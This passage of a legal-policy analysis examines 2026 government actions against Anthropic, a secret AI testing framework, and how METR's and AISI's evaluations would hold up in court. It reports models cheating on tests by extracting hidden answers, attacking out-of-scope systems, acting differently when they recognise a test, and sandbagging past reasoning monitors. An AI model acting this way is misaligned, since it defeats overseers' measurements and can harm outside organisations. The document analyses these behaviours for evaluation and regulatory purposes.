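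*Due process.* In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site. The statute barred review of his decision, but the D.C. Circuit still held that the company was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply. The case is probably the best precedent for a developer in Anthropic's position, but a win would bring a fairer procedure and not necessarily the model's return. In an emergency, the government may also act first and hear the company promptly afterwards. Commerce could argue that its June talks with Anthropic were that hearing.

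A developer or user could bring a free speech claim, arguing that a model's answers are protected speech or that officials acted to punish the company for its opinions. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Hegseth's reaction is evidence of his own views, but it does not prove why Lutnick acted.

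Anthropic did not need to test any of this in court, because the ban ended after 18 days. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington, D.C. on 23 June, asking the court to vacate the order (The Next Web (2026)). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it said was integral to its platform, and argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. No ruling appears to be public. Since Commerce has withdrawn the order, a judge would probably dismiss the case as moot unless Legion could show a real prospect of another ban.

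### Distrust of a company

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, was about the company and its terms. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do business with it.

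Federal law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The department gave its justification in a four-page memorandum, claiming that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during military operations and that the model might degrade over time or contain hidden biases.

Some of these claims were about measurable things, and the evidence went against the government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records as undisputed that a model does not change after delivery, that Anthropic cannot access it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before use. The record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss a hidden bias. The government eventually conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than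 any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its criticism, and had denied it a hearing it was due. She also found that the designation violated the statute and was arbitrary and capricious, partly because officials' conduct did not match their stated fear. A few days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its model on the ground that it was essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memorandum told the company that they were "very close" to a deal.

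Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. But he agreed with her that national security cannot end judicial review.

The government also excluded Anthropic under a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a designation the company must challenge directly in the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend it, weighing financial harm to one company against interference in military procurement during a conflict. At the hearing in May, the judges pressed both sides on the "black box" nature of the model, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. On 25 September the court ruled for the government. The Civil Rights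 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion that the Secretary "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the Act or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of new technology was his responsibility. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

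The two rulings concern different statutes, but they conflict on the constitutional claims. They also give mixed support to the idea that judgments about character are easy to overturn. The California court rejected a finding of untrustworthiness because nothing measurable supported it. In Washington, uncertainty about how models work helped the government, much as scientific uncertainty did in *Baltimore Gas*. Both courts reviewed a buyer's choice of supplier, and Lin accepted that the department may buy from whomever it likes. A regulator that banned sales to the public could not rely on that freedom.

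### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework for testing powerful new AI models before release. Developers would give the government access to the models for up to 30 days, and officials would test them and help choose "trusted partners" to use them early.

The administration finished the framework in early August and met companies to discuss it, but an official gave no details of its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported. Londoño (2026) writes in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that the public will not learn what makes a model "covered", how officials evaluate it, which companies they have invited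 or who the trusted partners are.

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that in June the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, puts the restricted period at two weeks and says that about 100 organisations, selected by unpublished criteria, have early access. She thinks developers probably comply because resisting would hurt them more than complying.

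Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the defendants as the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices for cyber policy and for science. The group also asked for a preliminary injunction. No ruling appears to have been made public by early December 2026.

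The judge in this Freedom of Information Act case will decide whether the government must release the documents, not whether the framework is lawful. The government may withhold properly classified information and companies' trade secrets. It has a weaker claim to withhold the document as internal deliberation, because the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that agencies must disclose the final policies they apply. If the group wins even a redacted copy, developers outside the scheme could see for the first time what the scheme covers.

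### Thresholds that exporters can read

Export control has long combined secret analysis with public numbers. De Mooy's examples are key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computer hardware, which let companies work out their duties while the government's methods stay classified. The chip rules that Commerce issued in October 2023 show how exact such a number can be. They rate a chip by its total processing performance,

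TPP = 2 × M × b,

where M is the peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it handles. One threshold is 4,800. A chip that performs 500 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so its maker knows before the first sale that it needs a licence for many destinations.

Companies can also design products to avoid published limits. Commerce's 2022 rules limited how fast chips could exchange data, and Nvidia soon sold versions of its chips in China that exchanged data more slowly. Commerce dropped that criterion in 2023. A published AI threshold would encourage the same response, which might be easier because a developer could train its model to do badly on one known test.

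No formula gives an AI model's hacking ability, so the framework could not copy the chip rules exactly. De Mooy suggests a public threshold for computation or capability to determine which models the government reviews, and then classified tests for those models. The EU and state laws already use computation thresholds in this way. Developers would know in advance whether a model faced review, but not whether it would pass.

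### When a voluntary scheme becomes reviewable

*Bennett v. Spear* (1997) lets courts review an agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act only if the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. Formally, a developer that declines to join the framework breaks no law, so there is no reviewable action.

In July, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order's pathway (S&P Global (2026)). His answer made the scheme sound less optional, and the threat was credible because it came weeks after the letter to Anthropic.

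Courts consider an agency action's practical effect as well as its label. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit reviewed a guidance document because the agency treated it as binding in practice, and the Fifth Circuit reasoned similarly about FDA's refusals in *NicQuid*. A developer would need similar evidence that a review is binding in practice, such as an instruction to delay a release or proof that officials restrict every model whose developer skips the review. One remark at a hearing would probably not be enough.

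The government could then answer that its threat rests on export law, where the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply. A developer might therefore get no review while the scheme is voluntary and very little once officials enforce it. The developer could reply that Executive Order 14409 is separate from the Export Control Reform Act, and that the exemption covers only what Commerce does under the Act. That seems the better reading, because the exemption is tied to functions under the Act, and a review led by the National Security Agency is not one of them.

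Developers could also challenge federal action on free speech grounds. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this "advice" as censorship. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) confirmed that officials may persuade but may not coerce others into suppressing speech. Developers could use these cases only if judges accepted that releasing a model is a form of speech.

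### The order and the framework under ordinary tests

If the usual doctrines applied in full, Commerce could not have punished Anthropic for serving foreign users between 9 and 12 June, because nobody could have predicted from the export rules that a chat would need a licence. Once the letter arrived, Anthropic knew it needed one. Fair notice does not stop an agency from imposing a new duty, so it alone would not have brought the models back.

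Other developers still could not tell what would lead to a similar letter. Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to rate how serious a safeguard bypass is, and it is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. Commerce could adopt a similar scale, but it would have to define the scores carefully and should be wary of a scale written by the companies being scored.

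The order would probably have failed the *State Farm* test. Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence but did not explain why the ban covered all foreigners. He also did not say whether Commerce had compared Fable 5 with rival models or considered a milder step, such as a deadline for a fix. CAISI's reported praise for the old safeguards would count against him if Commerce had it by 12 June. Kessler told Congress that the letter rested on an evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI, not his own bureau, does such assessments, but a court judges an agency by the reasons it gave at the time.

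Commerce's best defence would be that it was predicting a grave harm under uncertainty and with little time. *Ethyl* allows an agency to act on a modest chance of disaster. A classified evaluation might have shown such a chance, but it could support the defence only if it exists and a judge sees it.

The framework is harder to assess because little of it is public. Invited developers presumably know its terms, so they could not claim that the terms surprised them. A developer outside the scheme cannot predict whether its next model will count as covered. If officials penalised it because its model was covered, it could rely on the Freedom of Information Act provision that protects people from rules an agency should have published but did not. The Export Control Reform Act leaves that provision in force. A court reviewing whether officials had explained their reasoning would have no public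 record to examine, and the disclosure that the D.C. Circuit required in *Portland Cement* would be entirely missing.

The government has good reasons to keep part of this secret. Publishing the test questions would spoil them for later use. Details of what officials look for would show foreign services which attacks American defenders fear and which they have overlooked. Test reports may expose flaws that the developer has not yet fixed, and companies may share more if they trust officials to keep the information confidential. Londoño and De Mooy, who criticise the framework, accept that some technical details should stay classified.

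These reasons apply to the tests and their results, but much less to the definition of a covered model, the length of the review or the way to appeal. For example, an attacker would learn almost nothing from a public rule that required the government to review any model trained with more than a stated amount of computation and to explain any restriction to the developer in writing within 30 days.

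Courts can also review secret evidence. Judges can read classified material in private, and *Ralls* requires the government to give a company the unclassified part. A developer might receive a summary reporting that its model broke into 14 of 20 test networks with the safeguards on, and that the best rival broke into 3, without learning how the networks were built. It could dispute the number of attempts, the choice of rivals or the meaning of "broke into". If officials told the developer only not to worry, or not to release the model, it would have no findings to dispute.

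## One capability measurement and one behaviour measurement under legal review

Two evaluations from 2026 show how these legal arguments would apply to real AI tests. In June METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measured a capability by estimating how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. In September the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on a propensity, namely how often a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked computers it had no permission to access. Neither result has legal force, but a regulator could base a rule on either.

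### A time horizon with three values

METR expresses capability as a "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, and not how long the model itself keeps running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day, and recorded how consistently it finished each one. METR's method fits a curve to such results:

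P = σ(a(log h − log t)).

This is the standard model of test-taking, with the same S-shaped curve σ and time as the measure of difficulty. P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and a sets how sharply P falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which P is 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol often broke the rules. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the result depended on how it scored those runs:

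| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the widest interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

The estimates differ so much because the horizon lies near or beyond the longest tasks, where a small change in the slope of the curve moves the 50% point a long way. Suppose a model succeeds on 65% of four-hour tasks and 55% of eight-hour tasks. A curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 11 hours. If counting cheating as success raises the two figures to 67% and 63%, the curve reaches 50% at about 65 hours.

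Suppose a law imposed safety duties on any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that limit by METR's standard method and above it by both alternatives. Even the standard method's interval includes values above 24 hours.

A regulator that used 11.3 hours could reply that METR had settled its scoring rule before it tested this model, which helps with fair notice. But METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals partly by using other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. An American agency that relied on 11.3 hours alone would come close to a fault listed in *State Farm*, which is giving an explanation that runs counter to the agency's own evidence.

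Another awkward side effect of the standard method is that a developer might bring itself under the duty by training its model to stop cheating. Suppose a model can solve 70% of a set of long tasks honestly but cheats in half of its runs. If cheating counts as failure, it scores 35%. Training it to stop cheating would double the score to 70%.

Whether cheating should count depends on the purpose of the law. Regulators have good reason to ignore a stolen answer if the law concerns a model's ability to do a programmer's job, but perhaps they should count it if the law concerns hacking, because getting round a test environment's protections takes some of the skill that worries the legislature. The Commission lost the Dyson case because its test did not measure what the directive required, and a regulator that copied METR's scoring without checking it against the statute could make the same mistake.

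METR's independence would also be at issue, because its agreement with OpenAI required the company to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked some that rested on confidential information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. EU law requires a careful and impartial examination, so the Commission would be wise to run its own test.

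### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI designed its test after several incidents in which models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios written by an automated process. In each, the model had a difficult hacking exercise on a listed set of practice networks, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulated the computers and people that the tested model dealt with, so no real system was at risk.

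AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. It turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking) to see what the model itself would do. AI graders scored the transcripts using instructions that researchers had refined and checked against their own judgment.

The most serious outcome was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that the target uses. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached this outcome in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI does not believe that its prompts encouraged these attacks.

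Souly and colleagues don't give the number of runs behind those percentages in their discussion of the results. They set aside the 10 scenarios that most often produced attacks in early testing and used the other 90 to measure behaviour more broadly. If the 29.2% comes from those 90, it is based on about 450 runs. GPT-5.5's figure comes from fewer scenarios. The model sometimes ran out of turns before it reached an attack, so AISI treats the percentages as lower bounds.

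### What another laboratory would find

Neither evaluation is specified well enough for a second laboratory to be sure of getting the same figure. METR believes the rate of cheating depends partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. METR's result also depends on how much cheating it catches. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, and a laboratory without that access might miss some cheating and report a longer horizon.

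AISI's procedure is more complex. AISI used an internal version of Petri, an open-source testing tool, and the paper reproduces the starting conditions of five randomly chosen runs. A second team working from the paper would have to write most of its own scenarios, and a different simulating model might respond differently to the same action. AISI also made the simulation more realistic after an earlier round of tests, whose results OpenAI had included in its system card (a safety report that accompanies a release).

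OpenAI's own results rank the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

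These results don't contradict AISI's, because the tests differed. But a law that banned models with "a tendency to exceed their authorised scope" without specifying a test would be hard to apply, because both tests could fit its wording and rank the same models differently. Astra would look better than Sol on OpenAI's evidence and worse on AISI's, so the developer and the regulator could each present a respectable study. The first Chrysler case arose from a similar problem, since two dummies could both meet the specification and give different readings.

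Neither evaluation has an error rate like the one EPA had for its toxicity tests. METR's intervals account for chance, but not for the possibility that METR missed some cheating or wrongly flagged an honest solution. AISI's researchers checked the graders, but the paper's description of the grading gives no error rate. GPT-5.5's score of zero is some reassurance that the graders were not finding attacks where there were none. A regulator would need to measure the graders' error rate and publish it.

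### How much the conditions explain

A regulator would need a comparison like AISI's, which tested three models under similar conditions, to answer the "intrinsic property" argument from the titanium dioxide case. If the scenario alone produced the attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol should have attacked about as often as Astra, but it attacked about a fifth as often.

But the results also depended heavily on the instructions. The original instructions listed the networks that the model could attack, which did not include the public internet. AISI then added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." In the 10 scenarios that had most often produced attacks, the number of runs with the most serious outcome fell from 26 of 50 (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%).

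A developer would argue that the sentence fixed most of the problem and that any sensible customer would include it. The regulator would answer that 8% is still a lot of attacks after an explicit ban, and that many customers write careless instructions. Both arguments are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on whether the law concerns careful customers or all foreseeable ones.

The automatic replies are another weak point. In the same 10 scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. OpenAI could say that AISI had effectively approved the attacks. AISI points out that the reply is the default in widely used testing software, and that Astra sometimes went ahead after noting that no human had written the reply. A regulator could easily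 avoid this dispute by making the automatic reply a refusal.

Most scenarios began with a summary of the model's earlier work, like the ones software substitutes for the full history when a long session no longer fits in the model's memory. AISI also saw unsanctioned behaviour in scenarios without the summary. The rates with and without a summary are not comparable, because AISI had chosen the scenarios without one for producing misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol.

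There is also some evidence that the behaviour is not just a product of simulated computers. In July AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, across several models, with live internet access. It found that in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. This was still a test, though, and the cyber filters were off for Sol. OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet, which AISI regards as a possible contributing cause. AISI accepted that its design choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.

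Capability scores also depend on test conditions. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a well-defended practice network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists three caveats. The network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than intended. A laboratory that copied the network, including the router mistake, would probably reproduce the result, but a developer facing a ban could still argue that the mistake had made the network easier to break into.

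AISI has also found that raising the limit on computing power during a test changes the measured capability. It found that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the cheating METR encountered was not limited to one model or one set of tasks.

### A limit of 20%

Suppose a rule bans the release of any model that attacks outside systems in more than 20% of test runs. (A real limit would surely be far lower, but 20% keeps the arithmetic simple.) A laboratory runs the test 50 times, and the model attacks in 13 of them, or 26%.

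A 95% interval is a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. For 13 attacks in 50 runs, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives about 16% to 40%. The 20% limit is inside that range, so the test has not shown whether the model's true rate is above the limit. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% would produce 13 or more attacks in about 19% of 50-run tests.

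The outcome then depends on how the rule treats uncertainty. A plain limit compares the observed rate with 20% and ignores chance. A margin rule takes the interval into account. It can favour the developer by requiring the regulator to show that the whole interval is above 20%, or favour the regulator by requiring the developer to show that the whole interval is below it.

| Runs | Plain limit: model fails with | Regulator must show a rate above 20%: model fails with | Developer must show a rate below 20%: model passes with |
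|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 or more attacks | 16 or more | 4 or fewer |
| 200 | 41 or more | 52 or more | 28 or fewer |
| 500 | 101 or more | 118 or more | 82 or fewer |

With 13 attacks in 50 runs, the model fails under the plain limit and when the developer has the burden of proof, but it can be sold when the regulator has the burden. If the laboratory ran the test 200 times and the rate stayed at 26%, there would be 52 attacks and the model would fail under all three rules.

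Each rule leads to a different kind of mistake. Under the plain limit, a model with a true rate of 15% would fail a 50-run test about 12% of the time. Putting the burden on the regulator mostly prevents that, but a model with a true rate of 30% would then pass a 50-run test about 57% of the time, though it would almost never pass a 500-run test. More runs reduce both mistakes, while a margin rule only determines who suffers from them. EPA survived review of its toxicity tests partly because it had openly chosen how to balance errors, and an AI regulator could do the same.

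The rule has to name the formula for the confidence interval, because the choice can decide a close case. With 16 attacks in 50 runs, the Wilson interval starts at 20.8%, so the regulator wins, but the Clopper–Pearson interval, another textbook formula, starts at about 19.5%, so the developer wins.

It also has to deal with runs that are not independent. Five runs of the same scenario tend to end alike, so they give less information than five different scenarios. Statisticians allow for this with the factor

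1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With five runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so 450 runs are worth only 150 independent ones. If AISI's 29.2% rests on 450 runs, the interval is about 25% to 34% if all of them were independent, and about 21% to 39% if the five runs of a scenario always ended the same way. Astra would be over a 20% limit either way, but only just in the second case.

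Finally, the rule has to specify when testing stops. AISI has released a tool that saves money by running an evaluation only until the result is precise or stable enough. An evaluator who could stop whenever the result looked convenient would find violations that were not there. Publishing the stopping rule avoids the suspicion that this happened.

### Models that recognise a test

These calculations assume that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. That assumption may fail if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested. In legal terms, this is a problem of representativeness, as with the vacuum cleaners tested with empty dust containers in *Dyson*, except that a model can react to the test.

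Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs it recognises as tests and 20% of the runs it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%. The model would pass a 5% limit, then misbehave about four times as often with real customers.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found evidence of this effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert rule-breaking, and the rate of covert rule-breaking across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be being tested, and experiments showed that this awareness made covert rule-breaking rarer. OpenAI and Apollo could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

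Newer models have made the problem worse. Apollo's evaluators tested GPT-6 Astra and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as Transformer reported. Astra mentioned evaluations far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it writes down less of its reasoning. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. According to OpenAI's later system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed still more signs of evaluation awareness.

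The error can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra sometimes gave the simulated setting as its reason for attacking. A hypothetical model might attack in 35% of the runs it takes for simulations and in 5% of the rest. If it takes 80% of runs for simulations, its measured rate is 29%, about the same as Astra's, but its rate in real use would be 5%.

AISI thinks awareness may explain part of the increase from Sol to Astra, but can't tell how much. It is still concerned for three reasons. Astra attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. It also claimed to have found flaws in the simulation that were not there, for example by counting a 64-character code as 63 characters, so these claims may have been excuses. And the attacks broke the instructions whether or not the targets were real.

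A regulator that cited the 29.2% and ignored awareness would repeat the Commission's mistake over titanium dioxide. AISI's discussion would give a regulator a much better record.

Evaluators can also measure how realistic a test is. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes such a check on an evaluation published in April, and none of the models could reliably tell the test's transcripts from real deployment data. A rule could require this check before anyone relies on a behaviour rate. The check wouldn't be conclusive, because a model that hides its awareness of being tested during the evaluation might also hide it during the check, and Souly still discusses such awareness as a limitation.

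### Models that do badly on purpose

A capability test has the same weakness, because it assumes that the model is trying. Evaluators call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. A model that can solve 70 of 100 hacking tasks but deliberately fails 30 of those 70 would score 40 and pass under a limit of 50. Another laboratory using the same procedure could get the same wrong result.

In adversarial tests, OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected by systems that monitor its reasoning. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance but don't show that it often does so without being told. They are still a problem for the argument that capability scores are safer in court, because a score is reliable only if the model doesn't tend to underperform on purpose,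 and establishing that requires a finding about how the model tends to behave.

METR's problem with cheating is similar. Sol's measured capability ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 because of how often it broke the rules. In both cases, a regulator needs to know something about how the model tends to behave before it can trust the capability score.

The developer has little reason to complain if its model sandbags, since a low score helps the developer. The likely challengers are rivals or campaign groups who think the regulator cleared a dangerous model, and in the EU they would struggle to bring a case. Judges may therefore seldom consider sandbagging, even though it could do more harm than the errors that developers would sue over.

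### Drafting a behaviour limit

A legislature could write a behaviour rate in terms about as exact as any capability score. For example:

> A developer must not release a model that sends a command to a computer outside the permitted list in more than 20% of runs of Procedure 7. A model exceeds this limit only if the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, calculated from 500 runs, is above 20%.

The wording avoids "deceptive", "unsafe" and "tendency". Software can log whether a command went to a listed computer, so nobody has to decide what the model intended. Procedure 7 would fix the model version, tools and other settings that any written AI test needs. A behaviour test also needs these:

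- *A random draw of scenarios from a described pool.* In AISI's study, the 10 scenarios picked for producing attacks gave a rate of 52%, and a regulator that used only those would invite a charge of bias. Running 500 scenarios once each would also avoid the problem of correlated runs.
- *Fixed instructions on scope*, with and without an explicit ban. If the two rates are far apart, the regulator should say which one the limit applies to and why.
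- *A fixed reply to requests for permission.*
- *Comparison models*, and a program that always obeys the rules as the blank.
- *A realism check*, with a published result.
- *New scenarios for each round of tests*, with the method and the old scenarios published.

A capability rule needs most of the same things, plus a decision in advance on how to score cheating and some effort to detect sandbagging. Its threshold must also fall within the range the test can measure. A threshold of 100 hours would be hard to defend if the longest task in the test takes a person a day.

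### Can a behaviour rate be as objective as a score?

The best argument that a propensity measurement can support a ban comes from comparing the two evaluations. METR's capability figure changed by a factor of more than 20 with a single scoring decision, and METR would not vouch for it. AISI's propensity figure came from counting actions, and the difference between Astra and Sol is too large for chance to explain. A court that had to base a ban on one of these would have better reasons to choose AISI's. The Chrysler definition asks for the same result under the same conditions, and a large enough sample from a fixed pool of scenarios would provide that.

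The argument against is that a behaviour rate has no true value until someone chooses the situations, whereas capability is naturally read as the best a model can do. If one laboratory gets a capability score of 40 and another gets 60 by fair means, the second is closer to the truth, so better testing should raise the score. Astra's behaviour rates of 52%, 29% and 8% can all be correct, each for a different set of conditions, and further testing would not show which is the "real" one. Somebody has to decide which conditions matter, and a developer can call that choice arbitrary, an objection it can't make to a maximum.

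METR found some reassurance in GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour because OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A model could therefore meet a limit on detected misbehaviour by misbehaving less or by hiding it better, and the results would not distinguish the two.

The objection about test conditions has merit but isn't fatal, because regulators routinely choose such conditions. NHTSA, for example, chose a 30 mph crash into a fixed barrier, although accidents happen at many speeds. A regulator needs a statute that allows its choice and a reason for it, such as evidence of how customers instruct their models. Courts defer even more to a legislature that writes the conditions into law, particularly in the United States.

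Hidden misbehaviour is harder to address through the wording of a rule. It casts doubt on a low result much more than on a high one, because a model that attacks outside systems in a quarter of fair and realistic runs has shown that it will do so. A regulator can therefore defend a ban based on a high rate more easily than a safety certificate based on a low one.
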